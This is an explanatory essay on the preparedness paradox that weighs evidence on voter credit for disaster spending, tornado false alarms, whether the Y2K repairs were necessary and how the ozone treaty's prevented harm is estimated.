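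These results may be an example of the preparedness paradox. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters may ignore preparedness because they can't see what a disaster would have done without it, but they did not test this explanation. They did test some others. Voters gave no more credit for projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president to thank is probably not the main reason. Large projects earned no more credit than small ones.

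The type of payment mattered more, since voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not collective relief such as debris removal. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, which is too little to show whether voters would reward preparedness spending if it were paid to them directly. So voters may have been responding to money they received rather than misjudging how dangerous the hazard was.

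*Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a 2035 Initiative policy brief based on a 2022 paper by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness. This need not contradict Healy and Malhotra, because a voter can favour flood protection and still not know, on election day, that the government has paid for any.

A dramatic disaster can make preparedness popular for a while. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California's voters approved a measure providing $4.1 billion for flood control. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top priority. The change in the question explains some of that drop, but probably not all of it. Politicians may also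 overspend on protection that voters can see. Healy and Malhotra suggest airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 as a possible example.

### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

People who take a non-event as proof of a false alarm may pay less attention to the next warning. Tornado warnings are a good place to look for this "cry wolf" effect because forecasters issue many of them and nobody can prevent a tornado, so mitigation can't explain why one didn't appear. But forecasters usually count any warning without a tornado as a false alarm, including near misses in which the storm could easily have produced one.

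*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), by the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, provides the best-known evidence for the effect. It found that US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. Simmons and Sutter controlled for other influences on casualties but did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

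Surveys of what people did have given conflicting results. Trainor and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), found that people in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to take protective action. Lim and colleagues, in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people would act. People who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. Both studies found that people's beliefs about the local rate bore little relation to the actual rate. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest account of the cry-wolf effect, in which people keep track of false alarms and lose trust.

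Evidence from hurricanes also suggests that the effect can be weak. Dillon-Merrill's *How near misses influence disaster decision-making* cites Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's 1998 study of evacuation during Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, which threatened the Carolinas within two months of each other in 1996. Dow and Cutter found that the earlier false alarm played little part in people's decisions about the later storm.

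A laboratory experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), may help to reconcile these findings. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on the advice of a computer aid that sometimes gave false alarms. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, and cutting the rate slightly made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of frost improved their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. Enough false alarms can probably erode trust, but the evidence does not support the common fear that one or two will.

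### Crediting prevention for every non-event

People can also make the opposite mistake. In an old joke, a man snaps his fingers to keep elephants away and takes their absence as proof that it works. An article on near misses from AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety specialists, uses the same image to explain why precautions seem pointless to people who have never had a serious accident. The joke applies equally to people who pay for precautions, who may credit a useless one because no disaster followed.

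The council that raised taxes for the new gate would like to believe it saved the town. The contractor who fitted it can use the dry decade to sell gates elsewhere, and the engineer's reputation depends on the old gate having been dangerous. The people who ran Y2K repair programmes had similar reasons to believe in their work. Outcome bias makes all their decisions look wise when the result is good. Baron and Hershey also cite the psychologist Ellen Langer's experiments, in which people were less willing to sell a lottery ticket if they had picked its number themselves. They seemed to treat chance as partly a matter of skill, and a council that picked its own precautions might do the same.

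In the late 1990s, FEMA's Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. In February 2001, an earthquake struck near Seattle on the day the Bush administration cancelled the programme. Supporters credited the programme with limiting the damage, and Healy and Malhotra's contacts at FEMA also believed it had succeeded. They may have been right, but they had an interest in the answer, and we can't tell from their opinions how much damage the earthquake would have done without the grants.

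In the dam example, testing the scrapped gate would settle part of the argument, but neither side has much reason to pay for the test. The council might learn that it wasted the town's money, and the farmer might learn that the neighbours saved the farm.

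## Was the Y2K repair effort necessary?

The Y2K repairs are probably the best-known case of people paying for a precaution and then doubting that they had needed it. They are easier to judge than most precautions, because engineers could set a computer's clock forward to 1 January 2000 and see whether it failed. Those tests, and the faults that the repairs missed, support the warnings about business software far better than the warnings about microchips in machinery or a general collapse.

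### The fault and the repairs

Early programmers saved memory, which was then very expensive, by storing years as two digits. In 1999, a program could still calculate the age of someone born in 1965 as 99 − 65 = 34. In 2000, the same calculation gave 00 − 65 = −65. Depending on how the program handled negative numbers, it might stop, print nonsense, or drop the minus sign and treat the 35-year-old as 65.

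The fault could appear whenever a calculation spanned two centuries. Martyn Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, describes how Mary Bandar of Winona in the United States was invited in 1992 to join a class for four-year-olds. She was 104, but her year of birth was recorded as "88", and 92 − 88 is 4. Thomas also describes related faults: some personal computers reset their clocks to 1980, some programs used "99" to mark the end of a file, and some programmers had forgotten that 2000 was a leap year. Thomas led the international Y2K work of the consulting firm Deloitte & Touche, so he knew the repairs first-hand but also had an interest in their reputation.

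The most thorough repair was date expansion, changing every two-digit year to four digits. This removed the ambiguity for good, but all the programs and databases that exchanged dates had to change together. Windowing, which was cheaper, left the data alone and gave the program a rule for working out the century, such as treating 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Companies that exchanged data had to use the same window, and the rule would fail for dates past the end of the window. Many organisations replaced the whole system instead. They often added new features at the same time, ran late and cut testing short, which led to other failures.

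Nobody knows what the repair effort cost. The usual figure for the United States, about $100 billion, comes from the Commerce Department. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem oversaw American preparations. Its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), also gives estimates by the market-research firms Gartner and IDC and by a *Newsweek* journalist.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
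|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | US government and business | about $100 billion |
| IDC | United States | $134 billion |
| Gartner | United States | $150–225 billion |
| IDC | World | $320 billion |
| *Newsweek* journalist | World | $500 billion |

Thomas puts the worldwide cost of the repairs at $300–500 billion but says there is little good evidence for that figure. Some of the money was not an extra cost, because firms bought computers in 1998 or 1999 that they would otherwise have bought a few years later.

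### Evidence that the faults were real

In mid-1997 the carmaker Chrysler shut down its Sterling Heights assembly plant and set the clocks to 31 December 1999. The security system stopped letting anyone in or out, and the time clocks failed, so the company could not have calculated pay. In 1998 a Swedish utility reportedly ran the same test on a nuclear reactor's computers, which did not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Thomas took the Swedish story from a web page that collected such reports, so it is weaker evidence than the Chrysler test, which Chrysler's chairman described publicly. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Early birds fix the bug*, an analyst at an electricity company in Hawaii says that when the company tested its system, "it just stopped working".

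Faults could be rare in factory equipment. The food company Kraft tested 832 programmable controllers, the small computers that run production machinery. About 10% used dates in some way, and 4% of those had a fault, which comes to about three controllers, or 0.4% of the total. But Kraft relied on all of them for quality and safety, and it could not know which were faulty without testing them.

Other faults showed up in ordinary use. Corning, a glass manufacturer, found that its purchasing system crashed when staff entered contracts that expired in 2000, and needed several weeks to fix it. In the last days of 1999, card machines that the bank HSBC supplied to British shops began rejecting valid cards because the machines checked dates four working days ahead. Retailers said they had lost $5 million in sales. IndustryWeek's *The Real Year 2000 Nightmare* describes an aluminium smelter in New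 Zealand whose control program did not recognise the 366th day of 1996. The program shut down the smelting lines, and the damage cost more than NZ$1 million. This was a leap-year error, so it shows that a date error could damage machinery, but not how often two-digit years would.

The most serious harm on record came from a fault that the repairs missed. Nine British hospitals used a laboratory system called PathLAN to help identify pregnancies with a high risk of Down's syndrome. PathLAN had worked for a decade, but from January 2000 it calculated the women's dates of birth incorrectly. The risk depends heavily on the mother's age, as Rose's figures showed. More than 150 women received wrong results, so some who were at high risk were told they needed no further tests. The computers kept running, and the error was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed that an unusual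 number of babies had Down's syndrome.

Some repairs also did harm. According to Thomas, a botched Y2K fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours at the rollover, and for several days after that it received very little data from five satellites. In Manatee County, Florida, changes meant as Y2K fixes put wrong data on utility bills, and 20,000 customers got their corrected bills a month late.

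### Did 15 nuclear reactors shut down?

Thomas's list of failures after the rollover begins with 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States. The regulators' records do not support this claim, and the news page Thomas relied on has since disappeared.

Three American plants shut down on 30 and 31 December 1999, the last nearly 23 hours before midnight on New Year's Eve. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's statement *All Nuclear Facilities in Eastern United States Transition Safely Through Y2K Rollover* (2000) attributes one shutdown to a failed transformer and the other two to equipment problems, and says the regulator did not believe Y2K was the cause. In EHS Today's *Nuclear Plants Sail Smoothly Through Y2K*, the regulator's officials say that at least seven American reactors had Y2K glitches. All were in support systems, and staff fixed most of them by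 restarting a computer.

Results abroad were similar. According to NS Energy, the European Atomic Forum counted 16 computer glitches at nuclear plants worldwide: seven in the United States, five in Japan, two in Spain and two in the UK. Most affected monitoring or data transfer. One of the more worrying faults was at Fukushima No. 2, which is not the plant that melted down in 2011. The display of control rod positions failed, and operators had to read them from another computer, according to Computerworld's *Computer problems hit three Japan nuclear plants* (2000). IAEA's *No Immediate Y2K Implications for Safety of Nuclear Power Plants* (2000) says every country with nuclear plants had confirmed that the rollover caused no incident with safety implications.

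The number 15 may well have come from someone counting glitches as shutdowns. The American, Japanese and Spanish glitches add up to 14. The Senate committee also listed a system failure at a Ukrainian nuclear plant that cut power generation by 45%, which makes 15 in the four countries Thomas names. The Ukrainian failure could have taken a reactor out of service, but the committee warned that it had not been able to verify every incident on its list or trace each one to Y2K.

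### Quiggin's case against the repairs

In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the Australian economist John Quiggin argued that the repairs prevented some minor problems but that most of the money spent on them was wasted. He had already expressed doubts about the threat in a September 1999 article called "Y2K bug may never bite".

Much of Quiggin's evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. The country repaired only its critical systems, and most Y2K campaigners thought even those repairs were not very thorough. Quiggin wrote that Eastern Europe and poorer countries ignored the problem almost entirely. Taskforce 2000, a British body that campaigned for repairs, advised travellers to stay out of Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks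 around 1 January 2000. Yet little went wrong in those countries, and unprepared small firms and schools had few problems when they reopened in January.

Quiggin also thought that people could have predicted this. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting systems had to handle the new dates early. Gartner had predicted that 35% of all Y2K failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. But Quiggin knew of no reported failure of a critical system in 1999, so the same ratio would imply none in 2000.

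Quiggin preferred a policy of "fix on failure", which means waiting for a system to break and then repairing it. People deal with most software bugs this way. But he supported vigorous repairs to the few systems that an organisation could not do without even briefly, such as an aircraft's navigation computer.

Quiggin argued that few officials and managers made the case for fix on failure because they had little to gain from it. A manager who recommended it might save the company some money, but would take the blame, and perhaps face a lawsuit, if anything broke. Recommending that everything be repaired was safe, because people could credit the repairs if nothing went wrong. Quiggin suggested that these incentives explained why the panic was largely confined to English-speaking countries, where lawsuits over negligence are more common.

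That last argument explains why calm after the rollover could not discredit the repairs, but it is not evidence that they were useless. The evidence from financial years bears mainly on accounting systems, which look ahead, and not on programs that use only today's date. PathLAN, for example, gave no sign of trouble in 1999. The lack of news reports also doesn't mean that there were no failures. In surveys before the rollover, more than 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, though the public had heard about almost none of them.

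### Did the unprepared countries really do nothing?

Italy is Quiggin's best example because it was a rich country with many computers, but it spent more on Y2K than its reputation suggests. IDC estimated that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999, against $34 billion in the United States. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a UN-backed body that coordinated national efforts, divided the spending by the number of telephone lines to adjust for country size, and got $97 per line in Italy and $195 in the United States.

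This comparison understates the gap between the two countries, because the United States had done most of its work before 1999. IDC's estimate of total American spending, $134 billion, comes to about $780 per telephone line. If Italy did nearly all its work in 1999, it spent about an eighth as much per line as the United States. Telephone lines are a crude measure of how many computers a country has, but they are good enough to show that Italy did some repair work, though much less than the United States.

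Eastern Europe also did some Y2K repair work. PNNL's *Year 2000 rolls smoothly by Soviet-designed reactors* describes nearly two years of joint work at nuclear plants in nine countries, including Russia, Ukraine and Bulgaria. The US Department of Energy provided training and equipment, and some of the work finished just before the rollover. This is evidence against Quiggin's claim that the region did almost nothing. But the plants' critical safety systems were analogue and could not have had the bug, which supports the view that the region had less to fear.

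The Senate committee thought that forecasters had underestimated how much work countries did in the last two months of 1999. Many countries also set their computers' clocks back. A computer set to 1972, for example, avoids the change of century, and its weekdays and leap day still match those of 2000. The committee said that most fixes outside the United States were like this and would eventually need to be replaced by permanent repairs. Elsewhere, staff switched to manual operation over the rollover or stood by to deal with failures. These measures help to explain why there was so little disruption, but they also suggest that many countries could get through the date change without expensive repairs.

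Countries that started late gained a great deal from the work of those that started early, an effect known as spillover. In 1996, experts put the cost of repairing mainframe software at $1 to $2 per line of code and expected it to rise. Instead, automated tools brought it down to a few pennies per line. Early starters had also found out which equipment contained dangerous date functions, so later ones did not have to test everything again. Suppliers sent corrected software to customers around the world, and multinational companies repaired their foreign offices and pressed local suppliers to do the same.

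Quiggin had two answers to this. The first was that if the danger lay in vast numbers of individual devices, each needing its own check, information from America could not have fixed the ones in Italy. The second was that if copying was so cheap, Australia should have waited and copied too. The first answer is weaker than it looks, because many of those devices were the same models, and a test in one country could show that a model was safe everywhere. The second is a good argument about Australia, but it does not work for every country at once, because if they had all waited, there would have been nothing to copy.

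The remaining reply is that many failures went unreported because companies and governments had little reason to publicise them. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center's website, though reliable news services had reported many in those countries. The committee also reported that more than 15% of French small businesses had malfunctions in their finance, personnel or production systems, and surveys found computer failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain. The claim that nothing happened is therefore wrong. But if a firm repaired a fault before its customers noticed, fix on failure worked, so hidden failures of that kind support Quiggin's policy.

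### The small firms that took the risk

Small American firms come closest to a comparison group that made no repairs. ESJ's *Small Businesses Ignore Y2K at Their Own Peril* (1999) reports a Gallup survey for the education foundation of the National Federation of Independent Business, which found that 41% of small firms had done something about the problem by early 1999. BankersOnline's *Small Businesses Are Y2K Vulnerable* adds that almost a third of the small employers with equipment at risk had no plans even to assess it. In December 1999 John Koskinen, who led the US government's Y2K effort, was still worried about firms that planned to fix systems only after they failed. He said in The Christian Science Monitor's *The challenge of Y2K* that, in the worst case, some would go out of business.

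An estimated 1.5 million small firms had still not prepared by the rollover. Hoover (2000) reported in *Most small businesses win their Y2K gamble* that neither the NFIB nor the government's Small Business Administration received panicked calls on the first working day of the new year. A federal help centre took about 40 calls, roughly the same as on the days before. Some callers had corrupted spreadsheets, but none said they couldn't ship goods or pay their staff.

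Robin Guenier, who ran Taskforce 2000, argued in *Y2K aftermath* (2000) that those who did little and escaped were lucky, like a homeowner without insurance whose house does not burn down. But luck is a poor explanation for the escape of 1.5 million unprepared firms. If each had a 1% chance of serious trouble, about 15,000 should have had it, and the help centre would probably have heard from more firms than it did. A few quiet days can't rule out slower or unreported failures, but they suggest that the risk to a typical small firm was low.

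This does not show that large companies could have waited too. Many small firms used standard software, which its makers had already corrected, and could write invoices by hand for a week. A large company might have millions of lines of its own code that no outside supplier could repair. Guenier made a similar point about complexity, but Quiggin thought most systems in large organisations could also have waited. His view remains largely untested. Schools are even weaker evidence about large companies, because few lessons depend on a computer having the correct date.

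Some small firms did have trouble because they had not installed a patch. Shops that had not taken a free upgrade to CyberCash, a payment program, charged customers twice. A trucking firm in Portland lost access to all its accounting information because it had not upgraded its software. Unlike most of the evidence about small firms, these cases link the failure to the missing repair. They also show why fix on failure was so cheap for latecomers: the fix already existed. If every firm and software maker had waited, they would all have needed the same programmers in the same week.

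The warning about business software was therefore sound. Many systems contained the fault, it caused errors before and after the rollover, and repairs stopped those errors. Fix on failure would still have been sensible for many of these systems. It works when people notice the failure quickly, can do without the system for a while and can get a repair. PathLAN did not meet the first condition, because nobody noticed its failure for months.

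### Embedded chips

The most frightening predictions concerned embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts, pumps and medical devices. Thomas cites a British government report that there were about 7 billion embedded systems in 1996 and that around 5% failed tests for handling the year 2000. The failure rate for more sophisticated systems was 50% to 80%. Heathrow Airport told Thomas that it would have to close if its lifts failed.

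But a system could fail such a test and still do its job. The International Y2K Cooperation Center found that when a device in an electricity or telephone network "failed", it often just gave managers wrong information while the service continued. A pump that prints the wrong year in its maintenance log fails the test but still pumps water. Quiggin also pointed out that a brief loss of power, such as a battery change, would reset the date in many devices, so any of them that needed the right date to work would have broken down long before 2000.

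Testing eventually showed how exaggerated the fear about embedded chips had been. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, the Senate committee reported, test results had lowered the forecast to 0.001%, or one chip in 100,000, at least 2,000 times lower than before. The new forecast was made before the rollover, so it did not depend on the quiet January that followed. Repairs cannot explain the lower figure either if the tests covered unrepaired chips, as they should for a forecast of the underlying failure rate.

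Even when the average is that low, some places can have many more problems. Kraft's 0.4% was hundreds of times higher, probably because Kraft was testing factory controllers, which use dates more often than most chips, and because it counted any date-related problem. It was sensible to check equipment that could injure people or stop a factory. But the claim that chips would fail in large numbers was wrong, and the people who dismissed it were vindicated by better evidence than the calm after the rollover.

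Whether the fear was reasonable depends partly on when the evidence against it arrived. Quiggin thought the evidence against a large repair programme was sufficient by early 1999 and decisive by the middle of the year. But the forecast of 2–3% was still current in early 1999, and the tests that overturned it came at the end of the year. Before then, a sceptic could make a good argument about batteries and backup systems, but a hospital manager without test results had reason to keep checking.

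### Would society have collapsed?

Some people expected power cuts, bank failures and empty shops to trigger one another until ordinary life broke down. The official warnings were milder. In February 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem said in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that a long nationwide blackout was unlikely and that planes would "not fall out of the sky". It expected some disruptions, possibly serious ones, and thought local power cuts were a distinct possibility, but it had no data to suggest a national collapse. The fact that civilisation survived therefore does not show that the committee was wrong.

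It is a fairer answer to Koskinen, but his warning was conditional. According to Quiggin, Koskinen said shortly after the rollover that experts had convinced him two years earlier that the world as we knew it would end if nobody did anything more. People did a great deal more, so the calm in January was not a direct test of that claim.

There is some indirect evidence against the idea that failures would have cascaded. A cascade needs failures to start it and tight connections to spread them. Hundreds of failures occurred at the rollover, including a telephone outage of about three hours across parts of Montana and the breakdown of seven of the Navajo Nation police's eight dispatch servers. Staff worked around them, and none set off a wider collapse. Thomas, who defended the repairs, concluded that systems were less closely connected than people had feared and had spare capacity. The Cooperation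 Center likewise observed that the operators of power and telephone networks were used to keeping services going through technical faults.

These failures happened after the largest companies had repaired their most important systems and the links between them. Without those repairs, there would have been more failures at once, and perhaps too few people to deal with them. So the evidence can't show that a completely unrepaired world would have been safe. But critical services could keep running despite many faults. Together with the tests on embedded chips, this makes a general collapse unlikely even with far fewer repairs. Serious disruption to payments, payrolls and government benefits is more plausible.

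### Was the spending too high?

The Senate committee judged that the spending was necessary, given what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. The Cooperation Center agreed, and dismissed its critics as people not directly involved. Both had promoted the repairs, so their approval is not strong evidence. Quiggin also had a reputation at stake, because he had publicly predicted that the bug might never cause problems.

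Both sides accept that some money was wasted. Thomas describes suppliers who forced customers into unnecessary upgrades or refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. Guenier allowed that "perhaps companies did spend too much", and knew of no major organisation that had scaled its project down as it learned more. By November 1999, the Commerce Department thought the greatest costs had probably already been paid, so the much lower forecast for embedded chips came too late to save much money.

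The spending had other benefits. Many organisations made their first complete list of the computers and software they owned, and found systems they could merge or scrap. The US Defense Department, for example, had not known how many critical systems it had. But most organisations could have got these benefits more cheaply by just making the list.

Starting the repairs was reasonable. Nobody could know where the faults were without looking, some systems would fail before 2000, and the deadline could not move. Checking every device and replacing working equipment was much harder to justify. A cheaper programme would have repaired the systems that people could not do without, looked hard for errors that would otherwise go unnoticed, and fixed the rest only when they failed. Quiggin was probably right that organisations spent too much, but hardly anyone attempted the accounting needed to show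 that they wasted most of the money. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on the problem, yet the official report on its programme was only 17 pages long and did not compare the costs with the benefits.

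## How do we know that protecting the ozone layer prevented harm?

Scientists have better evidence about the ozone layer than about Y2K, because the harm began before most of the precautions did. They measured the layer getting thinner, worked out why, and have since watched it begin to recover as the chemicals responsible declined. So there is little doubt that the hazard was real and that the precautions worked. Scientists are far less certain how much harm the precautions prevented, because that depends on how much of those chemicals people would otherwise have used.

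Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, between about 15 and 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more sunburn, skin cancer and cataracts. The main chemicals that destroy it are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, insulating foam and spray cans.

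### How CFCs destroy ozone

CFCs were popular because they are so stable. They don't burn and are barely poisonous. But rain does not wash them out of the air, and almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main kinds, last about 50 and 100 years on average. Winds gradually carry them up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom can then go through a pair of reactions:

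Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle of two reactions. In the first, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving chlorine monoxide and ordinary oxygen. In the second, the chlorine monoxide reacts with a loose oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine. The chlorine is a catalyst, meaning the reactions do not use it up, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. It stops only when it becomes part of a less reactive compound, such as hydrogen chloride or chlorine nitrate.

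The Antarctic winter reverses that last step. A ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps air over the continent, where it becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the cloud particles, hydrogen chloride reacts with chlorine nitrate to form chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms. Free oxygen atoms are scarce at that height, so most of the ozone loss comes from a different cycle, in which two chlorine monoxide molecules combine and sunlight breaks up the pair. Within weeks, the chlorine can destroy nearly all the ozone at some heights.

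### The 1974 warning and its critics

In 1973 the British scientist James Lovelock, who had measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic, wrote that they posed no conceivable hazard. Two papers overturned that view a year later. Meadows (1999) recalled that one, by Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, showed that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone. The other, by the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, identified CFCs as a source of that chlorine.

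The first forecasts of ozone loss were modest. In Drollette's *Interview with Susan Solomon* (2023), Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who led an expedition to study the ozone hole, says that the 1974 warning implied a loss of a few percent in a century if people kept using CFCs at the same rate. The warning still prompted many Americans to give up spray cans that contained CFCs, and in 1978 the United States banned most such uses.

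DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, opposed restrictions on the grounds that nobody had measured any loss of ozone and the warning rested entirely on calculations. It argued that unknown reactions might remove the chlorine before it did any harm, and that volcanoes and sea salt released chlorine too. It also argued that waiting a few years for research would do little harm, while a ban would damage industries that employed hundreds of thousands of people. The company promised, in testimony to Congress and in newspaper advertisements, to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they threatened health.

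The doubts about the calculations were partly justified. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences' best estimate was that about 7% of the ozone would eventually disappear if CFC emissions stayed constant. Its estimate rose to 16.5% in 1979, then fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984, largely because chemists remeasured the speeds of important reactions and found that earlier values were wrong. By 1984 a sceptic could point out that the predicted loss had shrunk by about four-fifths in five years.

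### The hole that nobody predicted

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen sharply each spring. Until the early 1970s, the October average had been around 300 Dobson units, enough ozone to form a layer about 3 millimetres thick at ground-level pressure. By 1984, the layer would have been less than 2 millimetres thick. The academy's models had failed to predict this because they included only reactions between gases, not those on the surfaces of cloud particles.

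Governments had already adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) notes that it required only cooperation on research and monitoring. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 was the first agreement to set binding limits. It required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century and gave poorer countries a grace period. These cuts would not have stopped chlorine in the stratosphere from rising. Amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 turned the cuts into a phase-out and added more chemicals.

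DuPont resisted a phase-out until March 1988. Early that month, its chairman told US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, after a scientific panel found that ozone had also declined over the populated northern latitudes, DuPont kept its promise and announced that it would stop making CFCs. This was nearly 14 years after the warning. Solomon points out that CFCs were never more than 2% of DuPont's business, and that chemical companies could expect to sell the replacements.

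The critics were right that nobody had observed any damage in 1974, and that nobody could estimate it reliably for the next decade. But they were wrong to treat uncertainty as a reason to expect less harm. The models were missing some chemistry, but that chemistry made the loss far worse. Waiting was also more harmful than they claimed, because CFCs released during the delay would stay in the air for decades. Their argument about natural chlorine was wrong too, because rain removes nearly all the chlorine from sea salt and most of the chlorine from volcanoes before it can reach the stratosphere.

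Later evidence did not support dismissing the warning. Opposing an immediate ban on every use of CFCs may have been reasonable in 1974, when there was no good substitute for them in refrigerators. Opposing limits on spray cans was harder to defend because, as Solomon mentions, people could simply switch to roll-on or stick deodorants. Even a modest chance of harm therefore justified the change.

### Testing the explanation

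After the ozone hole was discovered, scientists disagreed about whether CFCs had caused it. Some thought that air with little ozone was rising from below. Others thought that a peak in the sun's activity had produced nitrogen oxides, which also destroy ozone. Each explanation implied something different about the air inside the hole, so researchers flew aircraft into it from southern Chile in August and September 1987. They found unusually low levels of nitrogen oxides and no sign of rising air. As the planes entered the hole, chlorine monoxide rose to more than a hundred times its normal level, and ozone fell sharply in the same places.

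If chlorine caused the hole, removing chlorine should help to close it. November 2026 figures from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the ozone treaties, show that countries have phased out 99.5% of the chemicals the treaty restricts. The chlorine and bromine from these chemicals are declining much more slowly because the gases last so long. Their level over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to where it was before the hole appeared, according to the UN World Meteorological Organization's report *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

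In a 2018 paper, the NASA scientists Susan Strahan and Anne Douglass used satellite measurements and found that chlorine in the Antarctic lower stratosphere had fallen by about 0.8% a year since 2005, and that winter ozone losses had fallen by about 20% over the same period. They compared years with similar amounts of nitrous oxide, a long-lived gas, to account for differences in how air had moved.

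A single year's ozone hole is a misleading measure of recovery because its size also depends on the weather. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere. The weather systems that usually disturb the polar vortex were weak that year, so cold air covered a larger area. Chlorine levels could not have changed nearly enough in a year to explain the difference. Paul Newman, a NASA ozone scientist quoted by NOAA, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. That is roughly 10–20% of its average area, which was about 9.6 million square miles.

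Peidong Wang, Solomon and colleagues separated the effect of the chemicals from that of the weather in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, published in *Nature* in 2025. They used models to work out at which heights and in which months ozone should increase as the chemicals decline, and how much it would vary by chance. Satellite measurements since 2005 matched the expected pattern, and by 2018 the match was close enough for the researchers to say with 95% confidence that the reduction in chemicals was the main cause of the increase. The result depends on models, but not on guessing how much CFC people would have released without the treaty.

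### The return of CFC-11

An accidental test of the treaty began around 2012, when somebody started making CFC-11 again. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so the amount in the air should have been falling steadily. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline had slowed by about half. They calculated that emissions had risen by around 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and concluded that the most likely explanation was unreported new production.

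In 2019, Matt Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Stations in South Korea and Japan had recorded high levels of the gas when the wind blew from there, and the team estimated that the region accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese factories using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. China increased its inspections and enforcement. Between 2018 and 2019, global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, returning to roughly their 2008–2012 level.

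This is good evidence that production rules control what reaches the atmosphere and that scientists can catch large violations. It does not directly test whether the extra CFC-11 damaged the ozone layer. The illicit gas added little to what was already in the air, so any effect on ozone was too small to distinguish from the effects of weather. Evidence that CFC-11 damages ozone has to come from the Antarctic measurements.

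Detection also depended on having stations downwind of the factories. The Ozone Secretariat reports a similar mismatch today for HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, with more of it in the air than countries' reports can explain. In November 2026, governments discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on how to run them.

### How much harm did the treaty prevent?

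Researchers estimate the prevented harm with "world avoided" simulations. They run a computer model of the atmosphere twice, once with the actual decline in ozone-depleting chemicals and once with emissions that continue to grow. They usually keep other influences, such as carbon dioxide emissions, the same. The model calculates how much chlorine reaches the stratosphere, how much ozone it destroys and how much more ultraviolet light reaches the ground. Some studies then use another model to estimate the effect on people or plants.

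The best-known example is *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* by Newman and colleagues (2009). They assumed that production grew by 3% a year and let the simulated winds and temperatures respond to ozone loss. The simulated world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. In the 2050s, the air above the tropics became cold enough for the kind of reactions that now cause the Antarctic hole, and ozone in the lower stratosphere there nearly disappeared. By 2060, sunburning ultraviolet light had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer.

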